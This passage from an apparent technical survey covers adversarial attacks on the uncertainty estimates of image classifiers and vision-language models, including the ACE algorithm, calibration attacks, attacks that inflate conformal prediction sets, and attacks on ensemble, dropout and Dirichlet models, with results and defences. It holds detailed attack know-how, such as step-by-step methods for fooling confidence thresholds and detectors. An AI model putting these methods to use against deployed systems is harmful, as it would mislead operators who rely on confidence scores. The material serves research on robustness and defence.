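The difference between FGSM and PGD explains much of the early optimism. Under FGSM, entropy was no lower for attacked images than for clean ones, and rejecting uncertain predictions raised accuracy. Under PGD, which also attacks only the label, nearly all the scores dropped far below 50%, so the system mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. PGD+, which deliberately attacks the uncertainty, lowered most of the scores further, but the detectors had generally already failed under PGD. Random noise of a similar size had almost no effect.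 On CIFAR-10, the attacked foreign images gave all three methods about the worst possible score.

HMC scored 60.16% on MNIST under the strongest attack, which is better than chance, although Feng and colleagues write that every method fails. On FashionMNIST it fell below 50% but still scored well above the other methods. These results give some support to the idea that a more exact posterior gives more reliable uncertainty, but the network was too small to show whether the advantage would last in a larger one.

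The tests leave two gaps. The detectors used entropy because mutual information had shown no advantage in the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment, so the claim that mutual information separates attacks better was retested here only in that experiment. The detection results also cover only the standard radii. An attack with a much smaller radius may barely cross the decision boundary, where entropy is high, and Feng and colleagues leave the effect of the radius on detection to future work.

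### Gradient steps as a measurement

Some methods use gradient steps to estimate uncertainty instead of attacking it. ODIN (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) detects out-of-distribution inputs by dividing the logits by a large temperature and taking one small sign step that *raises* the confidence in the predicted class. The step tends to raise confidence more for in-distribution inputs than for out-of-distribution ones, which widens the gap between their scores. MC-AA (Alarab and Prakoonwit, 2021) takes FGSM steps of several sizes in both directions and treats the outputs like an ensemble's predictions, so a wide spread means high uncertainty. In the logistic regression above, steps of ±0.1 move the probability between 0.62 and 0.82 for an input with a logit of 1, but only between 0.989 and 0.996 for one with a logit of 5. The spread therefore mainly measures closeness to a decision boundary,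 and an adversarial example that PGD has pushed far past the boundary would probably get a low uncertainty score from MC-AA as well.

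## Attacks that change confidence and keep the label

A label attack lowers the classifier's accuracy, so anyone who regularly checks a sample of its predictions will notice. An attack that keeps every predicted label doesn't change accuracy, but it damages the ranking of predictions by confidence, so a confidence threshold no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lending company that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. The company monitors its model's accuracy and may also pay for a service that screens inputs for suspicious perturbations. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company would therefore keep the predicted labels unchanged, but raise the model's confidence in bad applicants it already misclassifies as safe and lower its confidence in good ones. The company would then lend to the wrong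 people while its model's measured accuracy stayed the same.

### The ACE algorithm

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class and $\kappa$ the confidence score, usually the softmax probability of $\hat y$. For each image, the attacker does the following:

1. Compute the sign of the gradient of the confidence, $\eta=\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\kappa(x,\hat y))$.
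2. If the prediction is correct, lower the confidence with $\tilde x=x-\epsilon\eta$. If it is wrong, raise the confidence with $\tilde x=x+\epsilon\eta$.
3. Run the model on $\tilde x$ and stop if the label is still $\hat y$.
4. Otherwise halve $\epsilon$ and return to step 2. After 15 failed attempts, leave the image unchanged.

In the white-box setting, the attacker computes the gradient from the target model. In the black-box setting, the attacker computes it from an ensemble of substitute models and queries the target only for its labels.

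For a correct prediction with softmax confidence, ACE takes the same step as FGSM, except that it shortens the step if it would cross the decision boundary. The two steps have the same direction because the gradients of a probability and its logarithm have the same signs. For a wrong prediction, ACE takes a targeted FGSM step towards the class the model already predicts.

The four-feature logistic regression from the FGSM section shows why a small radius is enough. A step of size $\epsilon$ moves its logit by $5\epsilon$. Suppose the model predicts class 1 for two inputs, and only the first prediction is correct.

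| Starting radius | Correct prediction: logit, confidence | Wrong prediction: logit, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.73 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.75, 0.68 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.50, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.375, 0.59 (after halving to 0.125) | 1.65, 0.84 |

A radius of 0.06 is enough to reverse the confidence ranking of the two predictions, whereas changing the first label takes 0.2. An attack can also succeed partially, because AURC gets worse each time a wrong prediction rises above a correct one in confidence.

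Step 2 needs the true labels, which may be hard to obtain for a large-scale attack, so Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions instead. Some attackers don't need true labels. For example, someone who wants the lender to fail could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject".

### ACE on ImageNet classifiers and SelectiveNet

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on five pretrained networks using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows the white-box results as AURC times 1,000, with softmax confidence as the score. Accuracy did not change in any of these tests.

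| Network | Accuracy | No attack | Radius 0.00005 | Radius 0.0005 | Radius 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 81.0 | 291.5 | 553.3 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 112.0 | 377.3 | 624.8 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 82.6 | 261.0 | 521.6 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 103.4 | 361.7 | 572.3 | 617 |

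The last column follows from the error rate $e$ alone. In the worst ordering, every wrong prediction has a higher confidence than every correct one. The selective risk is then 1 up to a coverage of $e$ and $e/c$ at any larger coverage $c$, so the area is

$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{worst}}=e+\int_e^1\frac ec\,dc=e(1-\ln e).$$

ResNet50 has an error rate of $e=0.24$, so its worst possible AURC is 0.582. Ranking its predictions at random would give an AURC of about $e$, or 240 in the units of the table. At a radius of 0.0005, all five networks were worse than random, and at 0.005 EfficientNetB0 was within 1% of its worst possible AURC. At that larger radius, almost all of the 20% of predictions in which EfficientNetB0 was most confident were errors.

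The black-box attack took its gradients from ten ResNet50 networks. At radii of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05, it raised the AURC of the target ResNet50 from 69.9 to 141.9, 436.9 and 456.6. The AURC of EfficientNetB0, whose architecture was not among the substitutes, rose from 69.1 to 78.8, 185.1 and 300.9. The three other networks had AURCs between 298 and 360 at the largest radius, which is worse than a random ordering would give.

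A larger radius did not always do more harm. In the black-box test, VGG16 made more errors with a radius of 0.005 than with 0.05 at coverages above 60%. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the attack's single step, like FGSM's, sometimes goes too far to be useful, and they propose an iterative version.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output, or *head*, trained to decide which inputs to reject. With a VGG16 backbone on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet accepted 77.8% of the images and misclassified 0.67% of those. At a radius of 0.005, an attack on the rejection head raised that error rate to 7.72%, and an attack on the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%. The network's error rate on all images was 6.46%, so accepting every misclassified image would give an error rate of 6.46/0.778, or 8.30%, among the accepted images. At 8.29%, the rejection head accepted practically all of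 them. The same calculation for a ResNet18 backbone gives 7.98%, and the attack reached 7.96%.

The softmax attack did more damage even though the rejection head made the decision. Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that softmax gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. The next section covers their results for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

### Radii smaller than a grey level

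The two smallest white-box radii, 0.00005 and 0.0005, are 0.013 and 0.13 grey levels out of 255. ACE changes every pixel value by the same amount, so if the original image has 8-bit values, saving the attacked image in an 8-bit format rounds every pixel back to its original value. An attacker who uploads a photograph therefore gains nothing from ACE at these radii. These results apply only to an attacker who can give the network floating-point numbers directly, for example by tampering with the software that prepares its inputs. Such an attacker could often alter the reported confidence just as easily.

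Rounding also affects the headline result for ResNet50. A change of 0.005 is 1.3 grey levels, which a file stores as one level. The first halving, to 0.0025, still rounds up to one level, and the second rounds to zero. An attacker who saves ACE images to a file can change every value by one level or leave the image unchanged. The AURC of 555.4 relied on steps finer than one grey level, with an average radius of 0.0022 after halving. The black-box attack at 0.05 is more realistic in this respect because its average radius after halving was still five to seven grey levels for the five networks.

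Rounding defeats ACE at the smallest radii, but other attacks with an equally small average change could still work. On a linear model, changing the 13% of values with the largest gradients by one full grey level has at least as much effect as changing every value by 0.0005.

### Four calibration attacks

ACE reverses the ranking of predictions. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, instead measured how far an attacker can push confidence away from accuracy without changing a label. They defined four attacks:

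- The *underconfidence attack* shrinks the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival, $p_{\hat y}-\max_{j\ne\hat y}p_j$.
- The *overconfidence attack* minimises $1-p_{\hat y}$.
- The *maximum miscalibration attack* makes correct predictions underconfident and wrong ones overconfident. Like ACE, it needs the true labels.
- The *random confidence attack* draws a target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and pushes the confidence towards it. The resulting scores look less extreme than those of the other attacks but carry little information.

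The main version of each attack uses Square Attack's random search, but keeps a change only if it improves the objective without changing the label. Obadinma and colleagues removed Square Attack's initial perturbation, which tended to change labels. They attacked ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier built on attention instead of convolution. They used an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.05, about 13 grey levels, with up to 1,000 steps on each of 500 test images. The table shows ECE, with average confidence in brackets.

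| Attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | ResNet-50, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 (0.92) | 0.064 (0.88) | 0.035 (0.94) | 0.019 (0.98) |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 (0.47) | 0.572 (0.40) | 0.361 (0.61) | 0.396 (0.59) |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 (1.00) | 0.043 (0.97) | 0.028 (0.99) | 0.029 (1.00) |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 (0.50) | 0.616 (0.43) | 0.397 (0.62) | 0.419 (0.60) |
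| Random confidence | 0.558 (0.51) | 0.549 (0.47) | 0.344 (0.64) | 0.399 (0.60) |

The overconfidence attack lowered the ECE in two of the four cases. In those two cases, the classifiers were right more often than their confidence implied, so raising every confidence brought average confidence closer to accuracy. The attack also raised confidence in wrong predictions, but a defender who monitored only ECE would have seen an improvement.

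The random attack's reported ECE of 0.558 is higher than truly random confidences would produce. If confidences were spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 regardless of correctness, a classifier with 88.1% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.39. The gap suggests that the attack often overshot its targets.

### The upper bound on calibration error

Obadinma and colleagues also derived the largest ECE that any label-preserving attack can cause. Let $c_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be its confidence. ECE averages the differences $c_i-p_i$ within each bin before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative differences can cancel there, so ECE cannot exceed the average absolute difference:

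$$\mathrm{ECE}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|c_i-p_i|.$$

The confidence of a predicted class is at least $1/K$, since no other class has a higher probability and the probabilities add up to 1. A correct prediction therefore contributes at most $1-1/K$ and a wrong one at most 1. With accuracy $q$,

$$\mathrm{ECE}\le q\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)+(1-q)=1-\frac qK.$$

An attacker would approach the upper limit on expected calibration error (ECE) by giving every wrong prediction a confidence of 1 and every correct one a confidence barely above $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with accuracy $q=0.881$ and $K=100$, the limit is 0.991. The maximum miscalibration attack raised ECE from 0.052 to 0.606.

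The objective seems to explain the shortfall better than the limited number of steps, which is the reason Obadinma and colleagues give. The number of steps is unlikely to be the main reason, because in their own tests ECE began to level off after about 500 steps. The objective reaches its minimum when the two leading classes are tied, even if each still has a probability of 0.5. If all correct predictions ended at a confidence of 0.5 and all wrong ones at 1, the ECE would be $1-q/2$, or 0.56, close to the measured 0.606. Getting near 0.991 would require an objective that spreads the probability over all 100 classes, such as maximum entropy.

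### Keeping the label makes gradient attacks harder

Obadinma and colleagues also adapted PGD to the four attacks, using ten steps of 5/255. On CIFAR-100, the PGD version of the maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE of ResNet-50 only to 0.187, far below the 0.606 reached by the gradient-free random search version. On Caltech-101, the two versions were about equal, at 0.375 and 0.397. The CIFAR-100 result is a hardness inversion and reflects a weak white-box attack.

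A gradient step large enough to change the confidence much often changes the label as well. Obadinma and colleagues therefore applied only part of each update, with a dropout rate of 0.95 for underconfidence and 0.2 for overconfidence. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes the same problem for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a citation graph. Even minimal gradient-based changes to the graph often flip the label, so the paper proposes a separate attack algorithm.

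The PGD examples transferred better than those from random search. When Obadinma and colleagues computed underconfidence examples on ViT and tested them on ResNet-50, PGD raised ECE from 0.051 to 0.196, while random search raised it to 0.104.

### Detectors and recalibrated models

Obadinma and colleagues ran three existing attack detectors on their CIFAR-100 examples for ResNet-50. One estimates the local dimensionality of the network's features around the input, another measures the Mahalanobis distance from those features to the nearest class mean, and the third, SpectralDefense, looks for unusual frequencies in the image. The table shows detection accuracy in percent for attacks based on random search.

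| Detector | Ordinary label attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimensionality | 82.9 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 54.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 79.9 |
| SpectralDefense | 98.0 | 65.5 | 50.5 | 65.5 |

Accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points. SpectralDefense detected label attacks almost perfectly but did no better than chance on overconfidence attacks. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction barely changed, so a person inspecting them would probably miss the attack.

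Some confidence attacks are easier to detect. When the attacks used PGD instead of random search, all three detectors still recognised overconfidence attacks on CIFAR-100 with at least 84% accuracy. On traffic signs, they recognised every PGD version with at least 85% accuracy. The search algorithm seems to affect detection about as much as the attacker's goal does.

Better calibration before the attack did not help either. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ResNet-50 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images to 0.034, but after the maximum miscalibration attack the ECE was 0.643, slightly worse than without recalibration. With a more flexible method based on splines, the ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.681. Temperature scaling cannot undo an underconfidence attack because two tied logits remain tied when divided by the same number. The section on defences covers methods that reduced the damage.

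*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) addresses calibration under attack by generating images that the classifier labels correctly but with low confidence and adding them to the training data. *CalCErt* (2026) computes guaranteed upper limits on the miscalibration in each confidence bin of a medical image classifier under $L_2$ perturbations. Attacks cannot provide this guarantee because they only show that a certain amount of miscalibration is possible. To compute the limits, *CalCErt* uses both a limit on how fast confidence can change with the input and a statistical bound on the calibration measured from a finite sample.

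### Keeping a whole answer fixed

The most thorough successor to ACE concerns models that answer questions about images in free text. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) required the answer to stay the same, character for character. They used PGD within 8/255, saved every image as an 8-bit file, and generated the answer again from the saved image to check it, so their results survive rounding. The search could pass through images that changed the answer as long as the final image did not, which may explain why their PGD worked so well.

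They attacked seven ways of scoring confidence, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. They tested four models on three sets of questions, with 500 correct and 500 wrong answers for each combination. Before the attack, the median AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers was between 0.72 and 0.83. Afterwards, it was at most 0.09 in all twelve combinations. Of the 84 results, 83 fell below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, and the other was 0.52.

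In these tests the attacker knew which answers were correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker without this knowledge, who lowered confidence where it was originally high and raised it where it was low. For the two of the seven scores they tested this way, the median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. This attacker uses the original confidence as a substitute for the true labels, and a better confidence score is a better substitute. For example, completely reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20.

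The constraint fixes the chosen words but leaves the probabilities of all other words free. To test whether the attack works only because of this freedom, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also limited the change in the full probability distribution at each position to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.2. The attack kept 62% of its effect.

They also simulated a system that rejects low-confidence answers, with a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% on the balanced test set. After they adjusted for each model's normal error rate, accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using the threshold.

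Language models can also state their confidence in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks these statements, and the ECE increased in most of its tests on GPT-4.

### Attacks on conformal prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. In the version used by Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, the set contains every class whose score $f_k(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$:

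$$\Gamma(x)=\{k: f_k(x)\ge\tau\}.$$

To choose $\tau$, one collects the true-class scores on $n$ separate calibration images and takes the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th largest. With 99 images and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 90th largest. The set for a new image then contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is the *coverage* of the sets, which differs from coverage in selective prediction.

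The guarantee requires the new image to be *exchangeable* with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information. A deliberately perturbed image violates this requirement. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) distinguishes attacks that push the true label out of the set, which breaks the coverage guarantee, from attacks that maintain coverage but make the sets too large to be useful. These resemble overconfidence and underconfidence attacks, respectively, and neither has to change the top label. The following invented examples use softmax scores for four classes and a threshold of 0.1.

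| True class | Scores before | Set before | Scores after | Set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0.60, 0.30, 0.06, 0.04) | A, B | (0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02) | A |
| A | (0.85, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03) | A | (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15) | A, B, C, D |

The classifier predicts A throughout, so its accuracy is unchanged. In the first row the set no longer contains the true label, and in the second it grows to include every class.

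Bao and colleagues designed an attack for the second goal. The size of a set changes in whole numbers and has no useful gradient, so they replaced the count with a sum of sigmoids:

$$M_T(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\!\left(\frac{f_k(x)-\tau}{T}\right).$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, each term becomes 1 for a class above the threshold and 0 for a class below it. The attacker does not know $\tau$ because the defender chooses $\alpha$, so Bao and colleagues replace it with the true class's score, $f_y(x+\delta)$. They maximise the sum by gradient ascent from a random starting point, with projection after each step. They report larger sets than existing attacks produced on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

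That substitution makes the attack partly a label attack. At a low temperature, the sum counts the classes that score higher than the true class, so the attacker gains most by pushing wrong classes above it. The method does not keep the predicted label fixed, so a user who monitored accuracy could notice this attack, but not ACE or the calibration attacks.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that standard conformal prediction sets lose their guaranteed coverage under ordinary PGD when the threshold comes from clean images, while sets enlarged to allow for the perturbation keep it. For users who need small sets, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) leaves the standard sets unchanged and computes how far their coverage can fall, with a guarantee that holds for all perturbation radii at once.

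Another option is to calibrate on attacked images. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives conditions on the attack strengths at calibration and test time under which coverage stays close to its target. It also finds that adversarial training makes the prediction sets smaller. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites the opposite result, in which adversarial training produced larger sets even for clean images. Calibrating on attacked data may account for part of the difference, because set size depends on the calibrated threshold as well as the network.

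## Attacks on Bayesian, ensemble and Dirichlet uncertainty

ACE and the calibration attacks check that each perturbation leaves the predicted label unchanged. An attacker who only wants to lower a model's reported uncertainty can drop that check and follow the gradient of the uncertainty measure. This measure may be the variance across sampled models, the concentration of a Dirichlet distribution or the distance to a class centroid.

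### Three ways to make sampled models agree

A Bayesian network, a dropout network or an ensemble produces $S$ predictions for one image, with average $\bar p$. In the 2023 paper, Ledda and colleagues minimise the uncertainty $U(x+\delta)$ within a fixed radius and compare three ways of doing so:

- The *minimum variance attack* minimises the variance $V$ of the predictions directly.
- The *auto-target attack* minimises $-\log\bar p_c$, where $c$ is the likeliest wrong class. Carlini and Wagner had used this approach against the dropout detector.
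- The *stabilising attack* minimises $-\log\bar p_{\hat y}$, where $\hat y$ is the class the model already predicts.

Low variance only requires the models to agree with each other. If two models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the variance falls to zero when both move to (0.75, 0.25), but the predictive entropy stays at 0.562. The stabilising attack lowers both. No probability exceeds 1, so its square is at most the probability itself, and the variance for class $k$ is therefore at most $\bar p_k-\bar p_k^2$. Averaging over the classes gives

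$$V\le\frac1K\Big(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k^2\Big).$$

With ten classes and an average probability of 0.999 for one of them, the variance cannot exceed 0.0002, so pushing the average towards certainty forces the models to agree.

The auto-target attack also ends with the sampled models agreeing, but the input first has to cross the decision boundary. Suppose two sampled models in a two-class problem give the original class logits of 4 and 2, and the attack shifts both by the same amount.

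| Shift | Logits | Average probability of the original class | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2 | 0.93 | 0.0026 | 0.25 |
| Auto-target, −3 | 1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.69 |
| Auto-target, −6 | −2, −4 | 0.07 | 0.0026 | 0.25 |
| Auto-target, −9 | −5, −7 | 0.004 | 0.000008 | 0.025 |
| Stabilising, +3 | 7, 5 | 0.996 | 0.000008 | 0.025 |

Halfway through, only one of the two models has changed its prediction, so the variance is about twenty times its original value. After a shift of 6, the label is wrong and the uncertainty has returned to its original value. The auto-target attack needs a shift of 9 to achieve the same result as the stabilising attack does with a shift of 3.

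The results also depend on which image the attack saves. A label attack normally saves an image once the model misclassifies it, which can be when uncertainty is highest. When Ledda and colleagues instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty found so far, the initial rise in uncertainty disappeared.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, Ledda and colleagues attacked ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, with larger ResNets as a check. They tested networks trained with dropout, ordinary networks with dropout added afterwards, and ensembles of five networks. They ran 150 PGD steps of size 0.002 at $L_\infty$ radii from 1/255 to 8/255. For dropout networks, they averaged each gradient over 30 random passes and used 100 passes to measure the uncertainty.

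The stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the other two. This is surprising for variance, which the minimum variance attack targets directly. The gradient of the variance offers a likely reason:

$$\nabla V=\frac{2}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(p_k^{(s)}-\bar p_k\big)\nabla p_k^{(s)}.$$

The gradient of the variance weights each model's gradient by the distance of that model's prediction from the average, so it shrinks as the models come to agree. Ledda and colleagues minimised the logarithm of the variance instead because this worked better. The logarithm does not change the sign of any gradient entry, so when an attack steps using only the signs, it can help only by keeping small entries from being rounded to zero.

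Neither the stabilising nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy. The auto-target attack had less effect at small perturbations and did not always match the stabilising attack at 8/255, for instance on networks with dropout added after training. These networks also had a higher initial variance, which made it harder to reduce to zero.

At 8/255, all the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to on the order of $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout, although both had started at similar levels. Ledda and colleagues concluded that the ensemble was the least robust method they tested.

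They also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects, and the minimum variance attack had trouble lowering it there. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, lowered variance and entropy throughout the image. This attack erases the objects from the predicted map, so its predictions are visibly wrong, unlike those left by the stabilising attack on a classifier.

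### Distance-aware models

DUQ needs no sampling, because its uncertainty is the distance from the feature vector $f(x)$ to the nearest class centroid. The attacker picks that centroid and moves the features towards it:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-e_{\hat y}\rVert.$$

Ledda and colleagues argue that DUQ is especially easy to attack because changing its label also lowers its uncertainty, without extra effort. This is true only if the attack moves the input far enough past the point where the label changes. As an input moves from one centroid straight to another 4 units away, its distance to the nearer centroid rises to 2 at the midpoint, where the label changes, and then falls. A label attack that stops just past the midpoint therefore leaves DUQ's uncertainty near its peak.

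Another design, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), uses density instead of distance. As *probly* (2026) describes it, DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the network's features and treats a low likelihood as epistemic uncertainty, while the softmax entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty. To make DDU report low epistemic uncertainty, an attacker would need to move an image's features into a dense region. Carlini and Wagner's tests of an earlier density detector suggest that this is easy. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cautions that, even without attacks, the reliability of such single-pass estimates depends on the architecture and training choices.

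A test that attacks only the prediction is hard to interpret. For example, *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) applies FGSM, at step sizes of 0.01, 0.5 and 1, to a distance-aware model that predicts the wear of industrial bearings. The predictions stayed stable and the variance hardly grew, which the paper counts as resilience. However, a distance-aware model should become less certain as its input moves away from the training data, so a flat variance at the largest step could also mean that the model failed to detect the change.

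### Making foreign images look familiar

Overconfidence attacks are most harmful on out-of-distribution inputs, for which the model has no correct class to predict. The attacker takes an out-of-distribution image that the system would reject and perturbs it until the system accepts it.

To test this, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10, which they had used to train the models, with 900 from CIFAR-100, and perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images. They then rejected the most uncertain images first and plotted the accuracy on the rest. A perfect CIFAR-10 classifier would have 40% accuracy on the whole mixture. With ideal uncertainty, its accuracy would rise to 100% after rejecting the 900 CIFAR-100 images. With completely reversed uncertainty, it would fall to 0% after rejecting the 600 CIFAR-10 images.

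Without an attack, dropout and ensembles both detected the foreign images adequately. As the attack radius grew, they began to reject familiar images before foreign ones. At 8/255, the stabilising attack made both methods fail completely, while the minimum variance attack did less damage to networks trained with dropout.

Small perturbations also spoiled DUQ's ranking, but larger ones did not reduce its accuracy to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that foreign images may start too far from every centroid for the attack to bring them close. Another possible explanation is that they gave the DUQ attack only ten steps of 0.001, which can move a pixel by at most 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels. At any radius of 3/255 or more, the attack could not use the full perturbation allowed.

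### Dirichlet models

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, ran the same kind of test on four models that output a Dirichlet distribution:

- *PriorNet*, a version of the Prior Networks, learns from foreign images to give a flat distribution for unfamiliar inputs.
- *PostNet* estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an input.
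- *DDNet* learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble.
- *EvNet*, an *evidential* network, treats its outputs as amounts of evidence for each class and trains on squared error.

As the uncertainty measure they mainly used the *differential entropy* of the Dirichlet distribution,

$$h(\alpha)=\sum_{k}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_k)-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)-\sum_{k}(\alpha_k-1)\big(\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)\big),$$

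where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\psi$ the derivative of its logarithm. It is highest for a flat distribution. For two classes, parameters (1, 1) give 0 and (50, 50) give about −1.6.

PGD then either raised this entropy for in-distribution images or lowered it for out-of-distribution images, keeping each perturbation within an $L_2$ radius. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

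| Model | No attack | CIFAR-10 attacked, radius 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | House numbers attacked, radius 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 87.0 | 56.3 | 30.2 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 33.5 | 26.2 |
| PriorNet | 62.4 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 35.6 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| DDNet | 87.0 | 63.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.1 | 26.2 | 0.7 |
| EvNet | 88.0 | 51.7 | 24.6 | 9.5 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 33.3 |

At an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, every model did worse than random guessing, regardless of which images the attacker perturbed. PriorNet was a weak detector even without an attack, perhaps because its out-of-distribution training data came from CIFAR-100, whose images look very different from house numbers.

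MNIST was much harder to attack. With Japanese characters as the out-of-distribution images, PriorNet's AUROC was still 97.1% after an attack on the digits at radius 1, and fell to 8.7% only at radius 4. That radius is close to the 4.5 that Mądry and colleagues considered enough to confuse a person.

PostNet's high score under a large perturbation in one experiment is probably due to a failed attack. On a tabular dataset of electric motor measurements, its AUROC fell from 85.3% to 27.3% when the attack on foreign inputs had a radius of 0.5, then rose to 99.5% at radius 4. Kopetzki and colleagues attribute the rise to PostNet's density estimate. But an attacker with radius 4 could reuse the perturbation that worked at 0.5, so a competent attack would have lowered the AUROC at least as far.

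### Label attacks on Dirichlet models

Kopetzki and colleagues also ran PGD against the label and checked whether low entropy still identified correct predictions. They scored this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common the positives are. Their numbers make sense only if correct predictions are the positives, in which case a random ranking scores about the same as the accuracy. The table gives AUC-PR and accuracy, in percent, for CIFAR-10.

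| Model | Radius 0.2: accuracy | AUC-PR | Radius 0.5: accuracy | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 51.7 | 56.2 | 13.2 | 7.8 |
| PriorNet | 68.4 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DDNet | 59.1 | 78.3 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| EvNet | 48.8 | 57.2 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

Without an attack, the AUC-PR was between 92.9% and 98.7%. Most of the drop under attack is due to the loss of correct predictions. Three of the models still ranked their predictions better than chance at radius 0.2, but none did at 0.5.

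Entropy did not reveal the attacked CIFAR-10 images either. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing gives an AUC-PR of 50% and a completely reversed ranking gives $1-\ln2$, or 30.7%. At radius 4, PostNet scored 31.2% and DDNet 31.4%, so nearly every attacked image had lower entropy than the clean ones. On MNIST at the same radius, PGD cut DDNet's accuracy to 0.2%, but entropy still detected the attack with an AUC-PR of 86.3%. The paper's conclusion that none of these models can detect PGD label attacks is therefore too broad.

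*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) also examines this question, using FGSM on CIFAR-100. It measures accuracy and *vacuity*, the number of classes divided by the concentration, at different strengths of a training penalty on evidence for wrong classes. The penalty strength also strongly affects adversarial training and can make it ineffective. Tests of evidential models therefore need to report both the penalty strength and the attack radius.

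### What the certificates guarantee

Kopetzki and colleagues also computed robustness guarantees with *randomised smoothing*. This method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times and takes the majority decision between "familiar" and "foreign". If the majority decision has a probability of at least $q>\tfrac12$ under the noise, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

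in $L_2$ can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $q=0.9$, for example, the certified radius is 0.128.

The next table shows the percentage of images with a correct and certified decision, for models without adversarial training.

| Model | $\sigma=0.1$: CIFAR-10 | House numbers | $\sigma=0.5$: CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
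| PriorNet | 83.2 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| PostNet | 23.6 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DDNet | 63.7 | 27.9 | 53.0 | 77.6 |
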